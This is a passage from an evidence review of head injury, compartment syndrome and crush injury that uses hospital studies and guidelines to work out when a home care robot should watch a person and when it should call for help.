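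5. The pressure pushes the brain sideways and down. One pupil widens and stops reacting to light, one side of the body weakens, and finally the person stops breathing.

Arterial bleeding causes 85% of epidural haematomas, according to *A Case Report of Epidural Hematoma After Traumatic Brain Injury*. A German review, *Traumatic brain injury*, puts the figure at more than 80% and adds that younger people are affected more often because their dura comes away from the bone more easily.

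Because the skull has little spare room, a person can seem well for hours and then collapse much faster, even if the bleeding is steady. Under the American guidelines cited in the German review, surgeons should remove an epidural haematoma larger than 30 cubic centimetres, about two tablespoons, however alert the patient is.

### How often it occurs and how long it lasts

Textbooks treat the lucid interval as the classic sign of an epidural haematoma, but doctors have disagreed for more than a century about how common it is. *Cerebral Surgery*, an 1895 article in a British medical journal, reports an interval of consciousness in 14 of 27 cases of extradural bleeding and 9 of 21 cases of subdural bleeding. Short and Dunster (1940), in *Traumatic Extradural Hæmorrhage. Part I*, remark that surgeons rarely see the textbook picture, and that the lucid interval was usually absent in the cases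 they knew from post-mortems. A German review also describes it as rare. *Clinico-radiological correlation with outcome in acute epidural haematoma*, a study of 105 patients in Nepal, found no lucid interval in any of them.

This disagreement probably comes partly from how doctors define a lucid interval. Some require the person to be knocked out, wake up and then decline, while others include people who were never unconscious. It also depends on where the cases were collected. Post-mortems cover only people who died, many of whom were unconscious from the start. Modern hospitals may scan and operate on someone who is still alert, preventing the decline that would have completed the interval.

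A bleed without a lucid interval is simpler for the robot, because the person is unconscious or plainly unwell and the robot calls for help at once. Watching is for people who do have a lucid interval, and they are not a tiny group. *Prognostic factors for early functional outcome in patients with epidural hematoma* (Mercea, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that 115 of 225 patients at a Cape Town hospital arrived with a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 13 to 15, which counts as mild, and that 85 of those 115 went on to have surgery. Someone scoring 13 is not fully well, but the figures support Mercea and colleagues' warning that a good score on arrival can give false reassurance.

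The lucid interval is usually estimated to last minutes to hours. It can also be very brief, and the 1895 article mentions a person with a subdural clot who had no symptoms until two months after a fall. These ranges are too wide to give an onset hazard for each hour of the evening, but they show that no practical observation period could catch every bleed.

### People who talk and die

Doctors use the phrase "talk and die" for patients who speak after a head injury and later die of it. *An Unfortunate Incident of 'Talk and Die'* (Tripura, Singh and Prakash, 2025) describes a woman of about 40 whose husband banged her head against a wall at around 8:30 pm. She collapsed unconscious, came round, walked about 2 km and locked herself in a public toilet, where police found her dead the next day. Her body had no external injuries, but inside, doctors found a 6 cm crack in the skull and a pool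 of blood 15 cm long, 14 cm wide and up to 2.5 cm thick. The brain tissue was uninjured.

A robot in the house would have had reason to call an ambulance within seconds, because the woman lost consciousness. If it had arrived ten minutes later and found her on her feet, it might have seen no reason to call.

Some people who talk after a head injury and later die have no large bleed. Tripura and colleagues summarise a 1975 study by Reilly and others of 66 patients who had talked at some point after the injury. A quarter had no haematoma inside the skull at autopsy. Many of these had swelling around bruised brain tissue, and about half had damage from a lack of blood or oxygen. The robot should therefore respond to any decline, even if it does not fit the pattern of an epidural haematoma.

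Another cited report, from 1971, describes four patients with bleeding at the back of the skull who had a double lucid interval. They got worse, recovered without treatment, and then declined rapidly as the haematoma grew. If the robot finds someone confused and then clear-headed twenty minutes later, it should still call for help.

Tripura and colleagues conclude that everyone with a head injury should be observed in hospital for at least 24 hours, however minor the injury seems. Their evidence does not support such a broad rule. Studies of this kind begin with people who died, so they can't show how many others talked, went home and were fine. SBU's figure of 0.1% suggests that hospitals would admit about 1,000 people for each death, even among patients who had lost consciousness or memory, and some of those deaths would happen anyway.

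### Delay to surgery

Waiting longer for surgery seems likely to increase the risk of death, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Khan, Sharafat and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Pre-surgical Delay on Extradural Hematoma Outcomes*, studied 178 patients who had surgery for an epidural haematoma at a hospital in Peshawar, Pakistan. The 8 who died had waited an average of 16.4 hours between diagnosis and surgery, compared with 7.9 hours for the 170 survivors. Eight is a small number of deaths, and the paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of patients who had surgery within six hours, 62% and 37%.

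Mercea and colleagues found that patients with a good outcome had waited longer from injury to surgery than those with a poor outcome, a median of 35 hours compared with 19. This is probably because surgeons operated first on the patients in the worst condition, who were also the most likely to do badly. After adjusting for age and severity on arrival, they found no independent link between the wait and the outcome.

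They warn readers not to take this as evidence that delay is harmless. People who died before reaching the hospital are missing from the data, and anyone who had late surgery must have survived long enough to have it. Applying the result to a home robot raises another problem, because a person who spends an extra two hours at home with a growing bleed may arrive in a worse state. An analysis that adjusts for their state on arrival would then leave out some of the harm the delay caused.

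Severity on arrival was clearly linked to outcome. Of the 115 patients who arrived with a mild injury, 6 had a poor outcome when they left hospital, compared with 18 of the 62 who arrived with a severe one. This is consistent with calling for help at the first sign of trouble, while the person can still talk, but it does not show how many minutes the treatable window lasts.

### How a hospital ward watches

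NICE sets a minimum schedule of checks for patients admitted for observation. A fully alert patient, with a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 15, is checked every half hour for two hours, then every hour for four hours, then every two hours. The schedule starts after the first assessment in the emergency department and includes at least 17 checks in the first 24 hours.

If the patient gets worse at any time after the first two hours, staff go back to half-hourly checks and restart the schedule. If the patient's first score is below 15, the half-hourly checks continue until the score reaches 15.

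Each check covers much more than a question about how the patient feels. Staff record at least:

- the Glasgow Coma Scale score
- the size of the pupils and their reaction to light
- limb movements
- breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure
- temperature and blood oxygen

NICE also says staff should seek an urgent reassessment by a doctor if the patient becomes agitated or behaves abnormally, has a severe or growing headache, keeps vomiting, or develops a new sign such as unequal pupils. A one-point drop on the Glasgow Coma Scale also calls for reassessment if it lasts at least 30 minutes. Larger drops, such as two points on the movement part of the scale, call for it immediately.

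To avoid unnecessary referrals, a second trained member of staff should confirm the change before anyone contacts the doctor. If no second person is available, staff should contact the doctor without waiting. A robot could likewise ask a neighbour who is in the room for an opinion, and call for help without one if no neighbour is there.

If the person gets worse, the robot should call for help rather than return to half-hourly checks as ward staff do. On a ward, a doctor also reassesses the patient and may order an immediate scan, but at home more frequent checks would only record the decline.

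### The OCTOPUS trial

Swedish hospitals used to admit almost everyone with a mild head injury for observation. As CT scanners became common, doctors asked whether they could scan these patients at once and send home those with normal results. *Medical outcome after immediate computed tomography or admission for observation in patients* (af Geijerstam, Oredsson and Britton, 2006) reports the OCTOPUS trial, which tested this in 39 Swedish hospitals between 2001 and 2004.

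The trial included 2,602 patients aged six or over who had injured their heads within the previous 24 hours, with confirmed or suspected loss of consciousness or memory. All had a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 15, a normal neurological examination and no other injury that required admission. Doctors opened sealed envelopes that assigned 1,316 patients to an immediate scan and 1,286 to observation in hospital. Patients with a normal scan could go home unless the doctor had another medical or social reason to keep them. Doctors could scan an observed patient if they thought it necessary, and 111 had one. The observation group therefore tested watching with the option to act, which is what the robot would do.

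Three months later, the researchers sent out questionnaires and rated each patient's outcome on a scale from 1 (death) to 8 (full recovery). They had decided beforehand to accept scanning if the share of patients who had not fully recovered was at most 5 percentage points higher than with observation. This is called a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether one method is unacceptably worse than the other.

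| | Immediate scan | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully recovered at three months | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Death to severe disability | 4% | 4.5% |
| Deaths probably or possibly due to the injury | 2 | 1 |
| Non-fatal complications | 4 | 7 |
| Satisfied or quite satisfied with care | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Cost per patient, acute stage | €461 | €677 |
| Cost per patient after three months | €718 | €914 |

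Recovery was 2.8 points better with scanning (95% confidence interval, 6.1 points better to 0.6 points worse), so the result easily passed the 5-point test.

That test is weak evidence about missed bleeds, though. More than a fifth of the patients had not fully recovered, while only about one in 200 had a complication or died of the injury. Most of the slow recoveries must have come from concussion. If complications had doubled in the scanned group, the main result would have moved by only about half a percentage point. The trial also had only three deaths, far too few to compare death rates.

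Following individual patients gives stronger reassurance. About 6% of the scans were abnormal, leaving roughly 1,210 patients with normal ones. None of them later had a complication that required surgery or admission. When an event never happens in *n* patients, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, or 0.25% here. In its earlier review of series covering 54,000 patients, SBU also found only two confirmed and nine possible cases of someone getting worse within 48 hours of a normal early scan.

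Observation worked poorly for the slowest bleeds. Three observed patients needed brain surgery, which they had 43 to 74 days after the injury, and two of the three recovered completely. Their bleeds were found long after a normal ward stay would have ended. The trial can't show whether a scan on the first day would have found them, because a slow bleed may be too small to see then. Everyone in the trial who died or had brain surgery was over 57.

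Scanning was no worse than observation because it can find blood before it causes symptoms, and because very few patients in either group had a bleed that mattered. It was cheaper because a night in hospital costs more than a scan. Norlund, Marké and colleagues (2006), in *Immediate computed tomography or admission for observation after mild head injury*, put the average cost at €197 for scanning and €403 for observation. Follow-up cost slightly more for the scanned group, at €257 per patient against €237, but this barely reduced the saving.

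### What changes when the watcher is a robot at home

Everyone in the OCTOPUS trial was already in an emergency department because of a confirmed or suspected loss of consciousness or memory. A robot that followed the red-flag lists would have sent these people to hospital. The trial therefore supports scanning patients already in hospital instead of keeping them on a ward overnight, but it doesn't show that everyone who bumps their head at home should go for a scan.

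The cost comparison also reverses at home. Scanning saved money in Sweden because watching someone on a ward uses a bed and trained staff, and the scanner is in the same building. At home, the person already owns the robot that watches them, while a scan requires a journey, perhaps by ambulance, and a long wait. Cost therefore favours watching for someone with no red flag.

Watching at home is less safe than watching in hospital, because a home has neither trained staff nor a scanner. In the terms of the worked example, it has a lower cost, a lower sensitivity and a longer delay before treatment. No trial has measured the net effect of these differences. Hospital staff achieved the good results in the observation group, so a manufacturer should not present those results as evidence for its robot.

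Norlund and colleagues expect that some patients, such as elderly people who live alone, will always need observation in hospital. Elderly people who live alone are also the most likely to own a care robot. After any head injury, NICE allows discharge to an empty home only if suitable supervision is in place or the risk of late complications is negligible. A robot alone should not count as supervision.

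### Watching children before scanning

Doctors still often prefer to wait before scanning children with a head injury, mainly because of the radiation. According to SBU's 2006 report, the dose from one head scan is 15–30 milligray (a unit of absorbed radiation) for children under two, 30–60 for those aged 2 to 15, and 50–70 for adults. Young children receive a lower dose, but their tissue is still growing and they have more years in which a cancer could develop. SBU judged the risk very small for adults and for children over 18 months, and said doctors should weigh it case by case for younger children.

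Every scan carries a small risk of harm from radiation, including the great majority that turn out normal. Waiting avoids much of that risk because many concussion symptoms fade within hours. A doctor has reason to consider a scan for a child who has vomited and is still pale at six o'clock, but most of that reason is gone if the child is playing and eating at ten.

Many hospitals decide which children to observe using rules from PECARN, an American research network, which sort them into high, intermediate and low risk. A child aged two or older with no high-risk signs, such as an altered mental state, is at intermediate risk if, for example, they lost consciousness, vomited or have a severe headache. High-risk children have a scan, low-risk children do not, and the doctor can choose a scan or observation for those at intermediate risk.

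Da Dalt and colleagues strongly recommend observation first for the intermediate group, but they grade their recommendations on how long it should last as weak. They suggest at least four to six hours from the time of injury, and 24 hours for babies under three months. NICE's rule for children with one moderate risk factor has the same four-hour minimum.

The evidence for observing children for four hours is reassuring but limited. Alsuwais and colleagues cite a study of 676 children observed for that long. Only one had an abnormality on a scan, and that child did not need surgery. By the same rule of thumb as before, the rate of surgery could still be as high as 1 in 225. The evidence is much stronger for children whose first scan is normal. Among 13,543 such children who were admitted, none needed brain surgery, so the highest plausible rate is about 1 in 4,500. That study excluded children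 with clotting disorders or with a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain.

Studies of several hundred children are too small to identify the best length of observation. If watching for six hours instead of four caught one more serious bleed in every 5,000 children, a study of that size would probably show no difference. Researchers also can't simply compare children who were observed for different lengths of time, because a child's condition affects how long they stay. A child who is improving avoids a scan as the hours pass, while one who is getting worse is scanned early and stops being observed. Scans will therefore look less common among children observed for longer, even if the extra hours did not reduce scanning.

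Researchers can assess children who never have a scan only by whether they become ill later, so a small bleed that heals by itself goes uncounted. The true number of bleeds among observed children is therefore unknown, though this matters less for safety because the uncounted bleeds needed no treatment.

Watching for the same four hours at home would not be equivalent. NICE considers observing children under five difficult enough that only units with experienced staff should do it. A small child cannot say what day it is or describe a headache, and may be sleepy because it is bedtime. A robot that sees a young child hit their head should fetch an adult and not watch the child in that adult's place.

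### A blood test in place of waiting

Watching for a bleed takes time because an observer can't detect it until it causes symptoms. A blood test can shorten the wait because injured brain cells release proteins that reach the blood while the person still feels well. HTA syd examined 26 studies in which adults with a mild head injury had both a blood test and a CT scan.

Three proteins have the most evidence as blood markers of brain injury. S100B comes mainly from the brain's support cells, but also from fat and pigment cells, so an injury elsewhere in the body can raise it. It clears from the blood quickly, so doctors need to take the sample within six hours of the injury. GFAP comes almost entirely from these support cells. It appears in the blood within an hour and peaks at 20 to 24 hours, so a sample is useful throughout the first day. UCH-L1 comes from nerve cells and peaks at seven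 to nine hours.

The table shows what the pooled results would mean for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an injury that a scan would show. Specificity is the share of uninjured people whom the test correctly clears.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Injuries missed | Scans avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S100B | 93% | 28% | 7 | 259 |
| GFAP | 96% | 36% | 4 | 328 |
| GFAP with UCH-L1 | 95% | 29% | 5 | 266 |
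| UCH-L1 alone | 63% | 56% | 37 | 541 |

HTA syd itself reports fewer missed injuries, for example two for GFAP, but its figures fit a group in which 5% are injured, not the 10% it states. Its conclusion that testing could avoid about 30% of scans holds either way. It has moderate confidence in the sensitivity of GFAP, alone or with UCH-L1, and low confidence in that of S100B. There is too little evidence on UCH-L1 alone to support any conclusion.

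Most of the missed injuries were minor. In the S100B studies, 54 of 7,241 patients had a normal blood test and an abnormal scan, and three of them needed surgery. In the GFAP studies, 13 of 4,235 patients had the same combination, and none had surgery in the four of seven studies that reported on it. Nobody with a missed injury is known to have died of it. But an epidural haematoma can grow large while the brain tissue is still unharmed, as in the woman who walked 2 km, so a test for damaged brain cells might in principle come back normal early in such a bleed.

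A normal S100B blood test can replace the observation period. According to HTA syd, someone who goes home after a normal result should not need special supervision because of the head injury, though they should know which symptoms to come back for. This would spare relatives a night of waking the person and asking questions. Scandinavian guidelines have offered the test as an alternative to scanning some patients since 2013, but few Swedish patients benefit so far, and several large hospitals use it only occasionally.

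The GFAP test suits people who would otherwise have a scan, which the 40-year-old would not. HTA syd warns that testing people with minimal injuries could increase the number of scans, because most uninjured people test positive. If 1,000 people with falls like this one took the test and only one had a bleed, about 640 would go for a scan. Even if a home robot could take a blood sample, it would do better to ask this person some questions and check again later.

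## Compartment syndrome and crush injury

Muscles in the forearm and lower leg are wrapped in a tight sheath called fascia, which forms a closed space called a compartment. If the muscle swells, it has little room to expand, as with a bleed inside the skull. In acute compartment syndrome, the pressure in a compartment cuts off the blood supply to the muscle and nerves.

Compartment syndrome is rare. *Evaluation of Emerging Technologies to Aid in the Detection and Diagnosis* reports an incidence of 7.3 cases per 100,000 men and 0.7 per 100,000 women, most of them after an injury. A broken shinbone is a typical cause, but about 30% of cases involve no fracture, according to *Compartment and Crush Syndromes After Sleep Deprivation*. The cases without a fracture matter most for a home robot, because someone who twists an ankle on the stairs may stay on the sofa all evening instead of going to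 hospital, as they would with a broken leg.

### How swelling cuts off the blood supply

The syndrome usually develops in this order:

1. An injured muscle bleeds or swells, or blood rushes back into a limb that something has been pressing on.
2. The fascia does not give way, so the pressure in the compartment rises.
3. The pressure squeezes the smallest blood vessels until little blood gets through. The arteries carry blood at a much higher pressure and stay open.
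4. Without oxygen, the muscle becomes inflamed and swells more, which raises the pressure again.
5. Within hours, muscle and nerve begin to die. The person may be left with a weak, stiff limb or may lose it.

The treatment is a fasciotomy, in which a surgeon cuts open the fascia to give the muscle room to swell. It can save the limb if the muscle is still alive, but it leaves a large open wound, so surgeons do not want to do it on suspicion alone.

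A pulse is poor evidence of safety because the arteries stay open. *Acute Compartment Syndrome Following a Low-Energy Ankle Injury* explains that the pulse in the foot usually lasts until the compartment pressure exceeds the systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading. If blood pressure is 120/70, the muscle can be dying at a compartment pressure of 60 while the foot still has a pulse. A robot with a pulse sensor on the toe could get a normal reading throughout.

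### The pressure difference

To measure the pressure, a doctor pushes a needle or a thin tube into the muscle. The normal figure for a resting adult is about 8 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), according to *Acute Compartment Syndrome in Orthopedics*. This figure has to be compared with the blood pressure, because blood flows into the muscle only if it arrives at a higher pressure than the one it meets there. Doctors therefore use a difference:

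pressure difference = diastolic blood pressure − compartment pressure

A common rule is to operate if the pressure inside the muscle compartment is less than 30 mmHg below the diastolic pressure, the lower figure in a blood pressure reading.

For a person with a blood pressure of 120/70 and a healthy leg, the difference between diastolic and compartment pressure is 70 − 8 = 62. If swelling raises the compartment pressure to 35, the difference falls to 35, which is close to the threshold. At 45, the difference is 25, which is low enough for surgery under the rule. Someone with a diastolic pressure of 95 would still have a difference of 50 at that compartment pressure. Someone who has lost blood and has a diastolic pressure of 50 would cross the threshold at a compartment pressure just above 20.

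The rule comes largely from *Compartment Monitoring in Tibial Fractures* (1996), in which McQueen and Court-Brown monitored 116 patients with a broken shinbone for 24 hours. If surgeons had operated whenever the compartment pressure exceeded 30 mmHg, whatever the blood pressure, 50 patients (43%) would have had a fasciotomy. Only three patients had a pressure difference below 30 mmHg, and all three had surgery. None of the 116 had lasting damage at their last examination, at least six months after the injury.

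Three cases are too few to show that the rule is safe. No cases were missed among the other 113 patients, but by the rule of thumb for events that never occur in a sample, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 2.7%. Two of the three patients crossed the threshold only in the second 12 hours of monitoring, so a person whose leg seems fine at bedtime may still be at risk.

### What an examination can miss

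For most leg injuries, doctors and nurses examine the limb repeatedly rather than measure the compartment pressure. According to the ankle-injury report, the American College of Surgeons recommends examining high-risk patients every one to two hours for 24 to 48 hours.

In 2002 Ulmer reviewed how well these examinations work. BestBETs' *Diagnostic utility of clinical signs and symptoms*, an evidence summary for emergency doctors, reports that only four of the 104 articles read in full had usable data, covering 134 patients. The classic signs had a sensitivity of only 13% to 19%. *Is It Compartment Syndrome?* reports that only 11% to 15% of patients with a sign had the syndrome.

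Among 1,000 people with an injured leg, 30 of whom are developing the syndrome, a check with a sensitivity of 16% would find about 5 of the 30. If 14% of the people with a sign have the syndrome, about 30 others would get a false alarm. The check would correctly clear 940 of the 970 people without the syndrome, a high specificity of 97%. But 25 of the 965 people cleared would still have it, so a normal examination lowers the chance of the syndrome only from 3% to 2.6%.

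Ulmer estimated the chance of compartment syndrome at about 25% with one sign and 93% with three. But waiting for the third sign is dangerous because some of the signs appear only when muscle is already dying.

| Sign | When it tends to appear | What a home robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or growing pain that painkillers do not relieve | Early | Ask, and compare with earlier answers |
| Pain when someone else gently bends the toes or fingers | Early | Ask a neighbour to try it |
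| Tense swelling | Early, but hard to judge by touch | Ask if the limb feels tight |
| Tingling or numbness | Often before weakness | Ask |
| Weakness or paralysis | Late | Ask the person to move the foot |
| Pale skin or no pulse | Late and unreliable | Disregard a normal result |

This order is only a tendency. *Minimally Invasive, Bioadaptive Multimodal Sensor Probe with Safe Deployment* argues that even pain and tingling often come too late. The paper promotes a new sensor, but other doctors have reported similar problems. *Is It Compartment Syndrome?* refers to ten published cases of "silent" compartment syndrome, in which the patient was awake, alert and able to feel the limb but did not have the expected severe pain. *Early Detection of Compartment Syndrome With Minimal Symptoms* describes a 53-year-old woman hit by a truck 12 hours earlier. She had a broken shinbone but rated her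 pain at 3 out of 10 and moved the leg easily. Her doctors were discussing whether to send her home when a routine hospital protocol led them to monitor the pressure, which revealed the syndrome.

A re-check protects the person only if the sign it looks for appears while surgery can still save the limb. In an example with invented times but a realistic order of events, someone twists an ankle at 7 p.m., the pain becomes severe at 10 p.m., and the toes start to tingle at 11 p.m. Surgery can save the muscle until 3 a.m., but the person doesn't lose the ability to lift the foot until 3:30 a.m. A robot that asked the person to lift the foot every five minutes would find the problem half an hour too late. A robot that asked about pain once an hour would find it by 11 p.m. at the latest, with four hours left for surgery. How often the robot checks matters only if it is checking for a sign that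 appears early enough.

With the harms used in the head-injury example, checks that find 16% of cases make watching the best choice only when the chance of the injury is between about 1.6% and 2.3%. These limits do not apply exactly to compartment syndrome, because losing a leg is not the same harm as dying of a bleed. Repeated questions about pain may also work better than the single signs that Ulmer reviewed, though nobody has tested this with a robot.

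Any one early sign of compartment syndrome in an injured limb should be enough for the robot to call for help. These signs include pain that grows after a dose of painkillers, a limb that feels tight or numb, and severe pain when the toes are bent. The robot should also record when the person takes painkillers, since a growing need for them is itself a warning sign. These checks only work if the person is awake and able to answer. If the person has taken a sleeping pill or is drunk, the robot cannot usefully watch for compartment syndrome and should ask for advice at once.

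### Continuous pressure monitoring

A tube left in the muscle can record the pressure all night without depending on what the patient feels. Doctors reviewed ten years of records from 850 monitored patients with a broken shinbone and estimated its sensitivity at 94% and specificity at 98%. These figures are far better than Ulmer's for bedside signs.

The main objection is to the review's criteria for a genuine case. Surgeons operated on 152 patients, and a case counted as genuine if the muscle bulged through the cut, was discoloured or was dead. But swollen muscle may bulge when a surgeon opens the fascia even if it would have recovered without surgery, and a low pressure difference was one of the reasons for operating. A patient who never needed surgery could therefore count as a correct detection by the monitor. The rate of the syndrome was about 17% in the review, compared with 2.6% in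 the 1996 study. The review's patients may have had worse injuries, but some may also have had unnecessary surgery.

*Perfusion Pressure Lacks Diagnostic Specificity for the Diagnosis of Acute Compartment Syndrome* (2020) tried to avoid this problem. It followed 150 adults with severe leg injuries at seven American-style Level 1 trauma centres, which are equipped for the worst injuries. An expert panel reviewed each patient's data and judged how likely the syndrome was. A pressure difference below 30 mmHg for at least two hours had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 53% against the panel's judgement. When the researchers instead used surgery as the test of who had the syndrome, both figures fell to 50%, which is no better than chance.

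The panel's figures imply that about 4% of the patients had the syndrome. In 1,000 such patients, the threshold would identify about 33 of the 40 true cases, but it would also flag about 450 people who did not have the syndrome. The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain because only about six of the 150 patients had the syndrome. The low specificity estimate is more reliable because it is based on many more patients. An expert panel can also be wrong, but its judgement depends less on who happened to have surgery.

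Comparisons of monitored and unmonitored patients have not settled whether monitoring saves limbs either. OrthoEvidence's *Tibia Fractures* summarises a trial that randomly assigned 200 patients with a broken shinbone to monitoring or usual care, and concludes that monitoring did not predict compartment syndrome. *Continuous compartment pressure monitoring vs. clinical monitoring in tibial diaphyseal fractures*, by Al-Dadah, Darrah and colleagues, compared 109 monitored patients with the previous 109, whom staff had only examined. Surgeons performed fasciotomies on 17 of the monitored patients and 16 of the others, so monitoring hardly changed how often they operated. The syndrome is so rare that studies of a few hundred patients are too small to answer the question.

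*Diagnosing acute compartment syndrome*, a review of the evidence, is more favourable to pressure measurement. It considers measurement clearly more accurate than examination alone, and attributes its limited use to fear of unnecessary surgery. Both sides could be partly right, because a pressure that stays normal is good evidence against the syndrome, but a single low difference is weak evidence for it.

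### Newer sensors

Continuous monitoring requires a clinician to place the tube and the patient's consent (Duckworth and McQueen, 2013, *Continuous Intracompartmental Pressure Monitoring for Acute Compartment Syndrome*). A home robot would need a sensor that works from outside the skin. Researchers have recently published several candidate sensors, but none is ready for this use.

*Regional oximetry for diagnosing compartment syndrome* reviews devices that estimate how much oxygen is in the tissue. These could in principle detect the lack of oxygen as well as the pressure that causes it. *Noninvasive Compartmental Pressure Assessment With iCare in Healthy Individuals of Different Ages* tests a portable device that estimates pressure from the hardness of the tissue. The volunteers were healthy, so the results cannot show how many cases of compartment syndrome the device would detect. The multimodal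 probe mentioned above combines pressure with other measurements because its designers believe that pressure alone is not enough for a diagnosis, but it must be inserted into the muscle.

*An Innovative Non-Invasive Method for Early Detection and Monitoring* describes a splint that monitors limb temperature. The researchers tested it on patients with suspicious symptoms and counted everyone with a pressure difference below 30 mmHg as having compartment syndrome. If that threshold produces many false alarms, a splint that matches it perfectly will produce them too. Surgeons confirmed the cases by operating, but the earlier objection about who had surgery applies here as well.

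For now, a robot has to rely on questions. It could send a doctor a reading from one of these sensors, but it should not cancel a call because the reading was normal.

### What happens when the weight comes off

A crush injury is damage from something pressing on part of the body. If enough muscle is involved, it can lead to crush syndrome, an illness of the whole body that begins when the pressure ends. According to INSARAG's *The Medical Management of the Entrapped Patient with Crush Syndrome* (2023), guidance from an international advisory group for search and rescue teams, the risk depends on how strong the force is, how much muscle it presses on and how long it lasts. Pressure on a thigh or buttock is therefore more dangerous than pressure on a hand. INSARAG warns that one hour can be long enough, and that a person's own weight on a hard floor can be enough force.

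The trapped muscle runs short of oxygen and breaks down, but most of what it leaks stays there until someone lifts the weight and blood returns. Potassium from the muscle can then disturb the heart's rhythm within minutes and, in the worst case, stop the heart. Fluid also moves into the damaged muscle, so blood pressure may fall. Myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, clogs the fine tubes of the kidneys, which may fail over the following days. The returning blood can also make the muscle swell enough to cause compartment syndrome.

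The person's condition while trapped is therefore a poor guide to their condition after release. INSARAG notes that there may be no obvious injury, that pulse and blood pressure may be normal at first, and that someone who seems stable under the weight can get worse rapidly once it is removed. A reassuring first answer from the person is even weaker evidence of safety here than after a head injury, because the most dangerous moment has not yet come.

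### Calling before lifting

Suppose a wardrobe has fallen across someone's thigh. They are calm, say it doesn't hurt much, and ask the robot to lift it off. Lifting the wardrobe first and calling only if the person gets worse puts the steps in the wrong order. Once the weight is off, nobody can give treatment before the blood returns, and the danger to the heart may come before the first planned re-check. In Liu and colleagues' terms, treatment before release is an expiring option, and lifting the wardrobe ends it.

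Experts disagree about how long to wait before releasing a trapped person. INSARAG wants medical care to begin while the person is still trapped, including intravenous fluid at 1 to 1.5 litres an hour for the first two hours in adults. It also wants transport and a hospital arranged before release, but says rescuers should not delay release unnecessarily. Wood, Cowburn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Statement on the Pre-Hospital Management of Crush Injury*, make the earliest safe release a priority for British ambulance crews. They found that dangerous potassium levels are uncommon even after severe injury, and they worry that fear of them keeps people trapped for too long. They would still prepare a drip before release if this causes no delay.

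Most of the disagreement comes from the difference in setting. INSARAG writes for collapsed buildings, where people may lie trapped for days far from a hospital, while Wood and colleagues write for a country where an ambulance normally arrives much sooner. Both groups acknowledge that their evidence is thin.

Advice to the public is less consistent. The First Aid Training Cooperative, a British training provider, teaches people to release a limb at once if it has been crushed for less than 15 minutes, and gives different advice for longer crushing. *Crush Injury*, a page by another first aid trainer, quotes a British manual that tells helpers to leave a person in position after 15 minutes of crushing, and calls the reasoning nonsense. ANZCOR, the resuscitation committee for Australia and New Zealand, tells helpers to call an ambulance and then remove the weight as soon as they safely can.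 Farmer Health's *Crush injuries*, also Australian, tells people to ring the emergency number for advice before freeing anyone with a large area of crushed muscle.

An immediate call is right on either view, so a robot does not have to settle this argument. If early release is dangerous, the call brings people who can treat the person before the lift. If delay is the greater danger, the call need not add to it, because the robot can talk to the emergency operator while it moves into position. The operator can then decide whether to lift now or wait. If the call does not go through, releasing the person as soon as it is safe seems the better default in a home, where the person has probably been trapped for minutes rather than days.

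Weight on the head, neck, chest or abdomen can kill the person before help arrives, according to Farmer Health. The robot should remove it immediately if it safely can, and call for help at the same time.

Sometimes the person will get free before the robot can call. ANZCOR advises that everyone with a crush injury should go to hospital, even without pain or visible damage. This surely isn't meant to cover a foot that was under a chair leg for ten seconds, though a literal reading might include it. If a small area was squeezed briefly, the robot can watch for the early signs of compartment syndrome. If something heavy lay on a thigh, or the person was stuck for an unknown time, it should call. It should also pass on INSARAG's warning to avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, because they can harm kidneys that are already under strain.

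### The 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye

Most knowledge of crush syndrome comes from earthquakes. The two that struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023 killed at least 53,537 people there and 8,476 in Syria, according to *Hemodialysis Experience After Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*. *Evaluation of the clinical characteristics and outcomes of patients*, a study of intensive care units after the disaster, notes that crush syndrome is the leading cause of death among people rescued alive.

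Kundakci, Mirioglu and colleagues (2023), in *6 February 2023, orthopedic experience in Kahramanmaraş earthquake and surgical decision*, studied 233 patients with crush syndrome, who had spent an average of 42 hours under the rubble. Surgeons performed a fasciotomy on 41 of them (18%) and an amputation on 72 (31%). Amputations probably outnumbered fasciotomies because, after so long, much of the muscle was already dead and opening the compartment could no longer save it. *Crush injury syndrome in earthquakes*, which pools research on many disasters, lists a study of 649 child victims in Türkiye, of whom 59 had crush syndrome and 17 had compartment syndrome.

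The 2003 earthquake in Bam, Iran, shows more clearly how the risk to the kidneys grows with time. Wood and colleagues summarise a study of 638 people who had muscle breakdown after that earthquake. The 134 who developed kidney injury had been under the rubble for an average of 6.3 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for the others. They had also waited longer for fluids, 2.8 days compared with 1.2. When the researchers considered several factors together, time under the rubble was still linked to kidney injury, but the delay in starting fluids no longer had a clear separate effect.

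A robot cannot use these numbers to judge how dangerous 20 minutes under a wardrobe is, because they come from people who were trapped under far heavier loads and lived long enough to reach a hospital. The numbers do support starting a clock as soon as the weight falls on someone, because Wood and colleagues describe time as the only main risk factor that anyone can change.

### The long lie

Few people are ever caught in a building collapse, but many older people fall and cannot get up. A "long lie" usually means staying on the floor for an hour or more after a fall. The person's own weight presses their muscles against the floor, and they may also become cold and dehydrated, which makes kidney damage more likely.

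The one-hour threshold for a long lie is a convention. *Concept of the term long lie* found definitions ranging from 15 minutes to several days, which helps explain why estimates of its frequency differ. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* estimates that one in eight older people who fall have a long lie, while *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), the plan for a large English study, puts the figure at about one in five. That study will examine roughly 115,000 ambulance calls from Yorkshire, an estimated 16,000 of them involving a long lie. It also aims to find out how long a lie has to be before it does harm, which nobody yet knows.

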